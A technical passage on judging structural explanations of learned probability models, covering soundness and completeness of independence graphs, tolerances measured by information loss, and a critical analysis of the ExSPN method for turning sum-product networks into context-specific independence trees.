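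The review *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (2024) points out that a circuit's parameters have a probabilistic meaning, unlike the weights of an ordinary neural network. This also holds for random circuits, where all the sum nodes for one group of variables can share a single unobserved variable, as Peharz and colleagues note. Because the groups are random, though, there is little reason to expect this variable to correspond to something a doctor would recognise, like the patient type.

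### Soundness and completeness

An explanation of a learned distribution is sound if every independence it includes holds in that distribution, and complete if it includes every independence of the kind under discussion that holds there.

For graphs, Judea Pearl introduced a set of terms that cover the same ground:

- Independence map (I-map): whenever the graph separates two sets of variables given a third, they are conditionally independent in the distribution. This is soundness.
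- Dependence map (D-map): whenever two sets of variables are conditionally independent in the distribution, the graph separates them. This is completeness.
- Perfect map: both hold.

Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is an I-map of any distribution because it implies no independences, and a graph with no arrows is a D-map of any distribution because it implies every possible independence. Neither graph is useful unless it is a perfect map.

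No two of fever, cough and fatigue are independent, whether or not we condition on the third, so the fully connected graph over them is a perfect map, both sound and complete, but it is uninformative. A more useful explanation has to include the patient type. The graph with an arrow from patient type to each symptom is a perfect map of the distribution over all four variables.

When a Bayesian network is built from a graph, the graph is guaranteed to be sound. Every separation in it is an independence in the resulting distribution, whatever numbers go into the tables. Boeken and colleagues credit this theorem to Verma and Pearl (1990). An explanation extracted from another kind of model has no such guarantee, so someone has to check that it is sound.

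Completeness can easily fail, for example when one variable determines another. Suppose the bank's records contain both the postcode and an internal branch code, and each postcode has exactly one branch code and vice versa. A natural graph for the lending model has arrows from group to postcode, from postcode to approval and from postcode to branch code. Approval is independent of group given the branch code, because anyone who knows the branch code also knows the postcode. But d-separation misses this independence because the branch code isn't on the path from group to approval. Boeken and colleagues list deterministic relations like this one among the standard reasons a graph can miss an independence. An extended rule from 1990, called D-separation with a capital D, handles some of these cases if the user knows which relations are deterministic.

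Completeness also depends on which kinds of independence one counts. A graph that omits a context-specific independence, like the one in the drug example, may still be complete for ordinary conditional independence. Anyone giving an explanation should therefore specify which kind it is meant to cover.

For an auditor, an unsound statement is usually more dangerous than an omission. If a bank's board is wrongly told that approval is independent of group given postcode, it will stop looking for a problem that exists. But an omission can matter as much when the missing independence is itself alarming, such as the lending model's approvals being independent of income.

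### Exclusive-or

Some distributions have no perfect map. The standard example uses two fair coins, X and Y, and a third variable Z that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match (their exclusive-or). The four possible combinations of X, Y and Z are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 0.25.

Every pair of these variables is independent. For instance, Z has a 50% chance of being 1 whether X is 0 or 1, because Y is still a fair coin. But once one variable is known, either of the others determines the third. If Z is 1 and X is 0, then Y must be 1. The mutual information between X and Y is therefore zero bits without Z and one bit given Z.

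No directed graph is a perfect map of this distribution. An arrow between two variables means that nothing in the graph can separate them, so a perfect map can't have an arrow between X and Y, which are independent. The same applies to X and Z, and to Y and Z, so a perfect map would have no arrows. But a graph without arrows also implies that X and Y are independent given Z, which is false. This rules out all 25 directed graphs without cycles on three variables. The same argument works for Markov networks, with lines in place of arrows.

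No directed graph does better than one with arrows from X and Y into Z. This graph is sound because the only independence it implies, between X and Y, holds in the distribution, but it is incomplete because it misses the independence of X and Z and that of Y and Z. The distribution is symmetric in the three variables, so the arrows could equally well point into X or Y instead.

A short list describes the independences better than any of these graphs: "X and Y are independent, X and Z are independent, Y and Z are independent, and none of these holds once the third variable is known." So even when no graph is a perfect map, another format may still give a sound and complete explanation.

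The example depends on both coins being exactly fair. If each comes up 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, X and Z share about 0.03 bits of information, and so do Y and Z. Two of the three independences no longer hold, and the graph with arrows from X and Y into Z becomes a perfect map.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

"Faithful" already has two established meanings, one in causal discovery and one in explainable AI. In causal discovery, where researchers try to infer a causal graph from data, a distribution is faithful to the graph if it has no independences beyond those that d-separation implies.

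Boeken and colleagues illustrate a failure of this kind with a thermostat. Opening a window lets cold air into a room but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating. If the two effects cancel exactly, the room temperature is independent of whether the window is open, although two causal paths connect them. The distribution is then unfaithful to the causal graph. Many causal discovery algorithms have to assume that such cancellations don't occur, and nobody can test this assumption without knowing the graph. An auditor, however, has access to the model and can compare its independences with those in an explanation.

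In explainable AI, an explanation is faithful or unfaithful to the model it explains. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on it.

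Several of their guidelines carry over to independence structure. Human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility, so it can't establish that the explanation is faithful. An explanation also has to be tested when the model is wrong, so one shouldn't compare it with what the model ought to have done. A claim that some type of model is inherently interpretable needs the same testing as any other claim. People often make this claim about circuits, and the two circuits for a pair of coins show why it needs testing.

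The model's "reasoning process" is harder to define. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the literature assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, though they don't necessarily endorse this assumption themselves. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. For example, a method would be unfaithful if it reported a hidden variable for the four-branch coin circuit but none for the single product node.

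The rule is reasonable for explaining the learned distribution, but much less so for explaining the machinery. An engineer who wants to make the four-branch circuit smaller needs to know that it has four branches, even though a simpler circuit would give the same answers.

A structural explanation is faithful if it is sound and complete with respect to the learned distribution, within a stated tolerance. The explanation is judged against the model, as in explainable AI, and the test covers the independences that a graph misses, as in causal discovery.

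### Why a tolerance is needed

Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead, arguing that an interpretation is an approximation and so must deviate from the model somewhere. An independence statement, however, can be exactly true, though in learned models it hardly ever is unless someone built the independence in.

The two coins show why. Their joint table has four probabilities that add up to one, which leaves three free numbers. The coins are independent only if

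P(heads, heads) × P(tails, tails) = P(heads, tails) × P(tails, heads).

The solutions form a surface in a three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume, so numbers drawn at random land on it with probability zero. Meek proved in 1995 that, likewise, random parameters in any discrete Bayesian network almost never produce an independence that the graph doesn't already imply. Boeken and colleagues extend the idea to distributions of any form, proving that every distribution in which two variables are conditionally independent has others arbitrarily close to it in which they aren't.

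So it matters how an independence comes about. The coins are independent in the circuit with a single product node whatever probabilities the leaves contain, but in the four-branch circuit they are independent only while the weights satisfy the equation. Suppose training produces weights of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The coins then have about 0.0003 bits of mutual information, so they are no longer exactly independent. An explanation that lists no independences would be sound and complete, but it would omit the most useful fact about the model, which is that the coins are almost independent.

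Optimisers don't draw parameters at random, and exact independence can still arise when designers tie weights together or rounding happens to make two numbers equal.

Near-independence is common, even though the surfaces where independence holds exactly have zero volume. *Meta-Dependence in Conditional Independence Testing* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) describes earlier work by Uhler and others, which found that these surfaces bend so much through the space of distributions that most distributions lie close to one of them. An auditor should therefore expect to find many real but small dependences and to decide which ones to ignore.

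One way to set the limit comes from causal discovery. Under "strong faithfulness", a condition defined for Gaussian variables, variables that are connected in the graph must have a partial correlation above some number λ, and variables that are separated must have one below it. For other distributions, conditional mutual information can replace partial correlation. Mazaheri and colleagues use a cutoff of 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits), which they describe as deliberately small. They chose it to pick out dependences that statistical tests on samples of 20 or 50 cases could plausibly miss. An auditor with exact access to a model may well want a stricter limit.

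The measure has to apply to the explanation as a whole, because an explanation can mislead even when each of its statements is within the limit. In exclusive-or, each of the three pairs of variables shares zero bits, so each statement of pairwise independence passes any limit. But someone who concluded from those statements that all three variables are independent of one another would miss a full bit of information.

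### Information lost

Such a measure asks how well one could imitate the model if the explanation were true. Among all the distributions that obey the explanation, one takes the distribution Q that is closest to the model P. The information lost is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log₂ [ P(v) / Q(v) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values v. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe cases from the model with a code designed for Q. It is zero only if P and Q are the same.

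For a directed graph, nobody has to search for Q. A theorem that Mazaheri and colleagues take from Koller and Friedman's textbook says that the closest distribution is the product of the model's own conditional probabilities, with each variable conditioned on its parents in the graph:

Q(v) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

This is because the divergence splits into a part that doesn't depend on Q and a separate term for each variable. Each term is smallest when Q uses the model's own conditional probability for that variable.

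The loss then follows in a few steps. List the variables in an order in which parents always come before their children. By the chain rule, the model's probability is also a product, but with each variable conditioned on everything before it in the list:

P(v) = P(v₁) × P(v₂ | v₁) × … × P(vₙ | v₁, …, vₙ₋₁).

Dividing P by Q gives one ratio per variable, with all the predecessors in the numerator and only the parents in the denominator. The logarithm turns the product of ratios into a sum. The average of each logarithm is, by definition, a conditional mutual information. Therefore

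information lost = Σᵢ I(Vᵢ ; omitted predecessors of Vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ).

Each term is the information that the earlier variables give about Vᵢ once its parents are known. If the graph has every edge it needs, every term is zero and the graph is sound. The total is the same for every order the graph allows, because Q does not depend on the order.

For exclusive-or, take the graph without arrows and the order X, Y, Z. X has no predecessors, so it contributes no loss. Omitting the arrow from X to Y loses nothing, since the two are independent. Omitting the arrows from X and Y to Z loses one bit, since X and Y together determine Z. The total loss is the one bit of information that the pairwise checks did not detect. With arrows from X and Y to Z, the loss is zero.

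That zero also shows a limitation of the formula, which does not penalize the graph for being incomplete. A fully connected graph never loses information. Information lost measures only soundness, so completeness needs a separate check, such as whether deleting an arrow would keep the loss within the tolerance.

Now take the claim that cough and fatigue are independent given fever. As a graph, it has arrows from fever to cough and from fever to fatigue. In the order fever, cough, fatigue, the only omission is cough as a predecessor of fatigue, so the loss is I(fatigue; cough | fever). Among feverish patients, 73% have both other symptoms, 9% have only a cough, 9% have only fatigue and 9% have neither. Under independence the shares would be 67.24%, 14.76%, 14.76% and 3.24%. In bits, this gives

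0.73 log₂(0.73 / 0.6724) + 2 × 0.09 log₂(0.09 / 0.1476) + 0.09 log₂(0.09 / 0.0324) = 0.091.

The calculation for patients without fever is symmetric and gives the same number, so the average is 0.091 bits, or 0.063 nats. This is below the cutoff of 0.1 nats, so the claim would pass even though it is false.

### From bits to errors in probability

A doctor can't do much with the figure of 0.091 bits, but Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on errors in probability. P and Q differ in the probability of any event by at most the square root of half the divergence in nats, which here is √(0.063 / 2), or about 0.18. So for any set of symptom patterns, the explanation gives a probability within 18 percentage points of the model's.

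The model is small enough to calculate the differences themselves.

| Symptoms | Model | Closest distribution that obeys the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| None | 0.365 | 0.336 |
| Fever and cough only, or fever and fatigue only (each) | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| Cough only, or fatigue only (each) | 0.045 | 0.074 |
| Fever only | 0.045 | 0.016 |
| Cough and fatigue without fever | 0.045 | 0.016 |

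The error is largest for the event that cough and fatigue are both present or both absent. Its probability is 0.82 in the model and 0.705 under the claim, a difference of 0.115. The bound of 0.18 is correct but somewhat loose.

The row for "fever only" is more worrying. The model gives this pattern a probability of 0.045, but the explanation gives it 0.016, just over a third as much. The error is less than three percentage points, so it hardly affects the average, but a clinic relying on the explanation would plan for 16 patients in a thousand with an isolated fever instead of 45.

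Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that, in general, a small divergence limits the absolute error in every marginal probability but not the relative error. For example, suppose the model gives an event a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the approximation gives it 1 in 10 million, while everything else stays in proportion. The divergence is then less than 0.001 bits.

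Leland and Choi also show that a small divergence doesn't limit the error in conditional probabilities, which a doctor usually wants when seeing a patient. In the three-symptom model, a patient with fever but no cough has fatigue with probability 0.5. The claimed independence implies that the absence of a cough makes no difference, which gives a probability of 0.82. This error of 0.32 is well above the 0.18 bound from Pinsker's inequality, which applies to the probabilities of events but not to ratios of them, such as conditional probabilities.

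A tolerance on relative error is stricter. Leland and Choi also show that if every marginal probability under the explanation is within a factor of 1.1 of the model's, no event's probability can be off by more than 0.05. The claim about cough and fatigue would fail this test because its probability for "fever only" is too low by a factor of 2.8.

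## Converting a sum-product network into a tree of contexts

Each product node in a sum-product network treats certain variables as independent, but only in the cases that reach the node through the sum nodes above it. Explaining the network requires describing those cases in terms of things a reader can observe. ExSPN, an algorithm that Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2022) presented in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, does this by turning the network into a tree. The branches carry conditions such as "the patient has a fever", and the nodes show which variables are independent under those conditions. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had explained a joint distribution through context-specific independences before.

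Researchers could already convert sum-product networks exactly into Bayesian networks, but the results are hard to read. They also had several tools for inspecting sum-product networks, none of which list independences.

### An exact conversion with hidden variables

*On the Relationship between Sum-Product Networks and Bayesian Networks* (Zhao, Melibari and Poupart, 2015) proves that every sum-product network has an equivalent Bayesian network of manageable size. Its algorithm treats each sum node as a hidden variable, with the branch weights as its probabilities, and draws an arrow from that variable to every observed variable in the sum node's scope. The resulting graph has two layers, with arrows only from hidden variables to observed ones.

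The three-symptom circuit has one sum node, so the algorithm creates one hidden variable with two equally likely values and an arrow to each symptom. This is the graph with the patient type at the top, except that the algorithm doesn't label the hidden variable as the patient type.

The paper illustrates how the conversion handles context with a network whose sum node has three branches, weighted about 0.57, 0.17 and 0.26 after rescaling. The variable X₁ has probability 0.6 in the first two branches and 0.9 in the third, while X₂ has probability 0.3 in the first and 0.2 in the other two. Each variable has only two distinct probabilities across the three branches. Zhao and colleagues therefore store the probabilities in algebraic decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that identical subtrees can be merged. This keeps the size of the Bayesian network roughly within the number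 of variables times the size of the sum-product network. Summing out the hidden variables one at a time recovers the original sum-product network.

According to the paper, a product node means that the groups of variables below it are exactly independent, given the branch taken at every sum node on a path from the root to it. This describes the context correctly, but it refers to choices that nobody observes. The graph alone doesn't help much either, because when the root is a sum node, its hidden variable points to every observed variable. d-separation then finds no independences among the observed variables unless the hidden variable's value is known.

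Large networks make the problem worse. In *Visualizing and Understanding Sum-Product Networks*, Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito (2019) trained a network with 4,069 sum nodes on 128-pixel images of letters. Converting it exactly would put 4,069 unnamed variables above the 128 pixels. Karanam and colleagues argue that hidden variables make the converted network uninterpretable. That is hard to dispute for the letters, but it seems too strong for the three-symptom model, where a doctor might well guess what the hidden variable stands for.

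Butz, Oliveira and Peharz (2020), in *Sum-Product Network Decompilation*, proposed another conversion to Bayesian networks. They showed that compiling a Bayesian network into a sum-product network and then converting it back produces the original graph with certain extra arrows. Extra arrows can't make a sound graph unsound, but they can hide independences that the original graph showed.

### Inspecting a network without listing independences

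Vergari and colleagues visualised what individual nodes had learned by finding the most probable values of the pixels in each node's scope. They coloured those pixels black or white and the rest of the image red. The pixels in small scopes formed blobs, and those in larger scopes formed contours or whole shapes. In the networks whose scopes they plotted, at least 80% of the nodes covered only one to three variables.

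They also used the values of the inner nodes as inputs to a simple linear classifier. It classified 97.7% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 90.6% when it used the raw pixels. The nodes therefore contain useful information about the digit, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show which pixels are independent. The pictures also rely on the reader's ability to recognise shapes, which doesn't help with a hospital model, where the scope of a node is only a list of columns.

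*DeepNotebooks* (Völcker, Molina and colleagues, 2019) trains a sum-product network on a table of data and writes a report in a Python notebook. The report gives correlations and mutual information, describes the clusters that the sum nodes create, and estimates how much each variable affects a prediction. On data about suspected heart attacks, many measurements showed only weak pairwise links, although the researchers had chosen all of them for their value in predicting the diagnosis. Völcker and colleagues point out that correlation and mutual information consider only two variables at a time. Both measures therefore miss the dependence in the exclusive-or example. Völcker and colleagues leave extracting Bayesian and Markov networks to future work.

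The more recent *ExplainFuzz* (Baiget, Maene and colleagues, 2026) uses circuits to generate test inputs for software such as databases, and lets testers query the circuit directly. A tester can ask how likely a database query is to contain a HAVING clause given that it contains GROUP BY. An ordinary probabilistic grammar can't represent this link because it chooses each rule independently of the others. The circuit can, and its perplexity was lower by a factor of 1.27 across seven kinds of input. The answers are exact for the circuit, but the tester has to think of each question.

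### What a CSI-tree contains

ExSPN produces a context-specific independence tree (CSI-tree). Each node has a scope, the set of variables it covers, and a partition of that scope into groups. Each edge is labeled with a condition on observed variables, such as "X ≥ 0.5 and Y ≤ 1". The tree represents a node's groups as independent of one another whenever all the conditions on the path from the root to that node hold.

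Karanam and colleagues illustrate this with three yes-or-no variables, Write, Study and Pass, which presumably record whether a student wrote an exam, studied for it and passed. The root of the tree contains all three in a single group. It has two children:

- Under the label "not Write", the groups are Write, Study and Pass, each on its own.
- Under the label "Write", the groups are Write on its own, and Study and Pass together.

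According to this tree, studying and passing are independent for students who didn't write the exam, but may be dependent for those who did. The graph of a Bayesian network couldn't show this difference.

The tree also lists Write as independent of the other variables in both branches, but this is uninformative because a variable with a fixed value is independent of everything. The only useful independence in the example is between Study and Pass when Write is false. A reader who counts the independence statements in a CSI-tree should leave out those about variables that the labels have fixed.

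### The five steps of ExSPN

ExSPN needs a trained network and a table of data. It first puts the network into the normal form that Zhao and colleagues defined. In this form, the network is smooth and decomposable, the weights of each sum node add up to one, each leaf describes one variable, and each sum node covers at least two variables. A sum node over cough alone, with equal weights on leaves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, therefore becomes a single leaf with a probability of 0.5. Normalising doesn't change the distribution, but it can roughly square the network's size, because a part that several product nodes share may need a separate copy for each.

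In the second step, ExSPN assigns each row of data to branches. It evaluates the network from the leaves upwards, but at each sum node it keeps only the largest weighted input instead of adding them all. It then goes down from the root, follows the branch it kept at each sum node, and records the row at every product node on the way. For a patient with fever and cough but no fatigue, the two branches of the three-symptom circuit give 0.5 × 0.081 = 0.0405 and 0.5 × 0.009 = 0.0045, so ExSPN assigns the patient to the first. In the model, one in ten patients with this pattern belongs to the second type, but ExSPN assigns them all to the first. LearnSPN sorts the rows into clusters while it builds a network, so ExSPN can skip this step if those clusters were saved.

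The third step builds the tree. ExSPN visits every node of the network and treats it according to its kind:

- A product node stays and becomes a node of the tree.
- A leaf disappears, and its variable becomes a group of its own in the product node above.
- A sum node below the root also disappears. Its variables become one group in the product node above, and its branches become that node's children.

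For the three-symptom circuit, this gives a root with all three symptoms in one group and two children, each with the symptoms in separate groups. If several parts of the network share a node, ExSPN copies the node for each of them so that the result is a tree. Networks from LearnSPN are already trees. In networks with many shared nodes, such as the randomly laid-out RAT-SPNs, the number of copies could multiply with every layer.

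The fourth step finds a label for each edge. ExSPN takes the rows that reached the edge's upper node and trains a classifier to predict which went on to the lower one. In the experiments, the classifier was a decision tree at most two levels deep. ExSPN then scores each variable by how much the splits on it help separate the two sets of rows, and joins the variables that score above a threshold into a label. In the student example, this gives "not Write". Karanam and colleagues don't use the exact context of a product node because it would require a value for every combination of the node's variables, up to 2ⁿ for n yes-or-no variables. They also reject taking the label directly from the rows in the branch, because it would be sensitive to noise.

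A label rarely matches its branch perfectly. If the label for the first branch of the three-symptom model is "fever", 91% of feverish patients are in the branch (the label's precision), and 91% of the patients in the branch have a fever (its recall). These figures measure how well the label picks out the branch, not whether cough and fatigue are independent among feverish patients.

The optional fifth step prunes the tree by deleting any product node that too few rows reach, together with everything below it. The experiments used a stricter filter on the rules, which required precision and recall of at least 0.7 and at least five times as many rows as the smallest slice of data the learning algorithm would split.

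The total time grows with the square of the network's size and in proportion to the number of rows. Because the method uses data to assign rows, choose labels and prune, the same network can get different explanations on different datasets. An auditor who can't obtain the training records could sample artificial rows from the network, and the explanation would then at least reflect the distribution the model learned.

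### What Theorem 1 proves

The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, states that one can reconstruct the graph and scopes of the normalised network from its CSI-tree, and that the reconstruction encodes the same context-specific independences. The proof is an algorithm that reverses the third step. If every variable in a tree node has its own group, the algorithm creates a product node with one leaf per variable. Otherwise it creates a leaf for each variable that is alone in its group and a sum node for each larger group. The branches of each sum node are the tree node's children that cover the same variables.

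The reconstruction algorithm does not use the labels, so it would still succeed if every label in the tree were replaced with "the patient is left-handed." The theorem therefore shows only that the tree keeps the network's independence claims in their original contexts, which are sets of rows or hidden choices. It provides no support for the conditions a reader sees, because ExSPN writes those afterward to describe the contexts.

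The theorem also doesn't cover the weights or the probabilities in the leaves. Karanam and colleagues say that these could easily be stored in the tree but wouldn't make it more readable. Without them, one can't tell from the tree which independences hold in the distribution, since these can depend on a circuit's numbers as well as its shape. For example, the four-branch circuit for two fair coins has a sum node at the root, yet the coins are independent. A sum node at the root therefore doesn't imply dependence, although the paper takes it to imply that the three variables in the student example are dependent over the whole dataset.

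The algorithm can rebuild only what remains in the tree, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that pruning deletes. The theorem therefore applies to the full tree, not to the shorter one meant for people to read.

### Rules from eleven datasets

Karanam and colleagues tested ExSPN on one synthetic dataset, nine standard ones and one clinical study. They counted one rule for each node below the root of a tree, with the combined labels as the rule's condition.

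| Dataset | Variables | Product nodes | All rules, rows assigned during training | All rules, rows assigned afterwards | Reduced rules, rows assigned during training | Apriori rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Mushroom | 23 | 39 | 39 | 39 | 14 | 10,704 |
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 342 | 342 | 23 | 1,043 |
| NLTCS | 16 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 19 | 165 |
| MSNBC | 17 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
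| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 194 | 157 | 4 | 730 |
| Adult | 15 | 263 | 263 | 244 | 19 | 917 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 236 | 236 | 235 | 5 | 337 |
| Car | 7 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| Yeast | 9 | 181 | 181 | 181 | 10 | 50 |
| nuMoM2b | 8 | 104 | 104 | 98 | 31 | 21 |

When the row assignments came from training, ExSPN produced exactly one rule per product node on every dataset. This match mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the third step turns each product node into a tree node. The paper, however, presents it as evidence that ExSPN recovers all the independences in the network.

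The synthetic data comes from three clusters, each with a different pattern of dependence among four variables. All four are independent in the first cluster, the last three are perfectly correlated in the second, and the last two are perfectly correlated in the third. The reduced tree has three rules, matching the number of clusters. However, this is an easy test of the labels because the first variable alone identifies the cluster of every row. It averages 2, −8 and 8 in the three clusters, with a standard deviation of only 0.1.

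On the real data, the filter often removed most of the rules. It reduced the rules for Plants from 342 to 23, and the average number of conditions per rule fell from 9.6 to 6.2. Abalone went from 194 rules to 4, and the clinical dataset, nuMoM2b, from 104 to 31. Four rules are easier to read than 194, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the model's structure the other 190 described.

When ExSPN had to infer the row assignments after training, some product nodes got no rule. On Abalone, only 157 of the 194 product nodes got one, probably because no row's best path goes through the others. Suppose a sum node has two identical branches with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Every row goes to the first branch, so the second never appears in the explanation, although it contributes 40% of the node's probability.

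The number of filtered rules also changed, from 23 to 32 on Plants, from 4 to 8 on Abalone and from 19 to 12 on Adult. Both versions had the same number of product nodes, so these differences seem to come from how ExSPN assigned the rows and not from the models.

For comparison, the researchers ran Apriori, a standard algorithm that searches a table for associations of the form "rows with A usually also have B". Apriori produced far more rules than ExSPN on most datasets, such as 10,704 compared with 14 on Mushroom, but fewer on nuMoM2b, with 21 compared with 31. Its rules were also shorter, averaging 1.7 conditions on Plants.

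It is difficult to conclude much from these counts. The number of Apriori rules depends on the minimum share of rows in which a pattern must appear, which the researchers set between 1% and 50% depending on the dataset. The rules also describe different relationships, since Apriori rules are about variables that go together and ExSPN rules are about variables that don't affect one another.

### Agreement with known Bayesian networks

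Karanam and colleagues also sampled data from three small textbook Bayesian networks, whose independences are known, and ran the whole process on the samples. They counted a rule as correct if it agreed with the original network for at least 80% of the data points in its context. By this measure, 10 of 12 rules were correct for both the Earthquake and Cancer networks, and 22 of 25 were correct for Asia.

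In the Earthquake network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may call when they hear it. Under one of the two incorrect rules, burglary and earthquake are independent when the alarm sounds, and under the other, they are independent when it doesn't. But knowing whether a common effect occurred makes its causes dependent, as with the student's bug and flawed theory. Cancer has the same pattern, with pollution and smoking as the causes. Asia also has a more basic mistake, a rule that smoking and bronchitis are independent in one context, although smoking directly causes bronchitis in that network.

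The score of 10 out of 12 depends on how one counts. The twelve Earthquake rules are the six pairs of burglary, earthquake, John's call and Mary's call, listed once with the alarm and once without. One could equally read them as two statements, each claiming that all four variables are independent in its context, and both would be false.

The check was also lenient because it took the true independences from each variable's probability given all the other variables, whereas a rule fixes only the variables in its own context. Under one of the 22 Asia rules that passed, smoking is independent of shortness of breath given a condition that doesn't include bronchitis. The rule passed because the check held bronchitis fixed. But in the Asia network, smoking causes bronchitis and bronchitis causes shortness of breath, so smoking and shortness of breath are dependent unless one knows whether the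 patient has bronchitis.

These scores compare the rules with the source of the data rather than with the learned network, so they can't distinguish errors in learning from errors in explanation.

### The gestational diabetes tree

The clinical data comes from nuMoM2b, an American study of women who had not given birth before. The researchers used eight variables: gestational diabetes, age, race, education, body mass index (BMI), number of pregnancies, and two about smoking. They published the first two levels of the tree, which splits first on gestational diabetes. Among women without it, BMI is independent of the other variables. Among women with it, BMI depends on age, race and education.

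A doctor could understand this statement without knowing anything about sum-product networks, which is the purpose of the method. The paper reports that David Haas, its domain expert and one of its authors, validated the independences, but it doesn't describe how he judged them or whether he rejected any. His approval suggests that a specialist finds the tree plausible, but it can't establish that the tree accurately represents the model.

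The claim about women without gestational diabetes is also somewhat doubtful. BMI varies with race and education among American adults, so there is probably some dependence in this group too. The dependence may have been too weak in these data for the learning algorithm to detect, or the network may represent it below the two published levels of the tree. The label "no gestational diabetes" may also describe a slightly different group of women from the one in which the network treats BMI as independent. The published tree doesn't show which explanation is right, but someone with the trained network could calculate the mutual information between BMI and education among women without the condition.

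## Hidden components described in observable terms

The doubt about the gestational diabetes tree applies to every CSI-tree. A product node makes its groups of variables independent given a hidden component, which is one branch of a weighted sum in the circuit. The tree labels that component with a condition on observed variables, such as "no gestational diabetes". But some patients who meet the condition belong to a different component, and some patients in the component don't meet it. The circuit therefore doesn't guarantee the independence for the patients the label describes.

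The three-symptom model is small enough to show how much goes wrong. The figures below for this model come from direct calculation, not from Karanam and colleagues' experiments.

### What the label "fever" lets in

Cough and fatigue are exactly independent given the patient type. Suppose an explanation describes the first type as "fever". Among patients with fever, cough and fatigue occur together with probability 0.73, compared with 0.672 if they were independent, and their mutual information is 0.091 bits. They are dependent because 10% of patients with fever belong to the second type, so a cough is evidence about a patient's type and therefore about fatigue.

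There is a simple formula for the error. Suppose a label depends on cough and fatigue only through the type, and a share p of the patients who meet it belong to the first type. Then

P(cough and fatigue) − P(cough) P(fatigue) = p(1 − p)(0.9 − 0.1)².

For "fever", this is 0.09 × 0.64 = 0.058, the difference between 0.73 and 0.672. The first factor, p(1 − p), depends on how mixed the labelled patients are, and the second on how much the two types differ.

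ExSPN's filter requires a precision and recall of at least 0.7 and a minimum number of rows, but it does not account for the second factor. A label can therefore pass the filter and still be badly misleading. If 70% of the labelled patients belonged to the first type, cough and fatigue would still share 0.26 bits, compared with 0.32 bits among all patients. A label can also fail the filter and do no harm. If the symptom probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, even a label no better than a coin toss would leave a difference of only 0.0025.

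A label can also make a true statement trivial. In the student example, Write is trivially independent of the other two variables under the label "not Write". The independence of fever and cough within a patient type is informative, but it is trivial if the type is labeled "fever", because all its patients then have a fever. Under that label, the only claim left to test in the three-symptom model is that cough and fatigue are independent, which is false.

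### Sorting patients by their symptoms

ExSPN compares its labels with its own assignment of rows to branches, since nobody has recorded the true types. In the three-symptom model, this assignment puts patients with two or three symptoms in the first group and the rest in the second. The label "fever" matches the first group with a precision and recall of 0.91, well above the threshold, even though the independence stated using that label does not hold.

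Sorting patients this way also creates a dependence of its own. Nobody in the first group lacks both fever and cough, because a patient with only one possible symptom left can't have two. The other combinations have these probabilities within the group:

| | In the first group | If fever and cough were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.82 | 0.828 |
| Fever only | 0.09 | 0.082 |
| Cough only | 0.09 | 0.082 |
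| Neither | 0 | 0.008 |

Fever and cough share about 0.013 bits here, much less than 0.091, and the dependence runs in the opposite direction. In the first group, a patient without a fever always has a cough, whereas a patient with a fever has one with probability 0.90. Group membership is a common effect of the symptoms, so knowing the group makes them dependent, just as knowing that an experiment failed makes the student's bug and flawed theory dependent.

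The label "at least two symptoms" would describe the group perfectly, with precision and recall of 1, but the claim of independence would still be slightly false. For that claim to be true, the group must also match the hidden component.

### Sum nodes as hidden variables

Each sum node can be treated as a hidden variable with one value per branch. Peharz and colleagues found that the original way of doing this left part of the model undefined.

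Suppose the root of a hospital's circuit has two branches, which happen to correspond to infected and uninfected patients. Below the first branch is another sum node, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 for two strains of the infection. The circuit doesn't specify strain probabilities for uninfected patients, because the strain makes no difference to their symptoms. But a joint distribution over all the hidden and observed variables has to assign strain probabilities for uninfected patients too.

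Peharz and colleagues add a "twin" of the lower sum node, which supplies the missing probabilities whenever the choices higher up bypass the original. The enlarged circuit gives the same probabilities for the observed variables as before. They prove that each weight of the original node is then the probability of taking its branch, given that the choices above lead to the node. They also prove that each hidden variable is independent of everything that isn't below it, given the hidden variables above it. The circuit can therefore be drawn as a Bayesian network that includes its hidden variables.

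The twin's weights are arbitrary, as long as they add up to one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the strain is independent of infection, but with 0.5 and 0.5, which Peharz and colleagues consider a natural choice, it depends on infection. The choice doesn't change any probability the hospital could check. If every twin copies its original's weights, all the arrows between hidden variables disappear, leaving the two-layer network of Zhao and colleagues. An explanation of how the hidden components relate to one another may therefore reflect an arbitrary choice of weights rather than a fact about the learned distribution.

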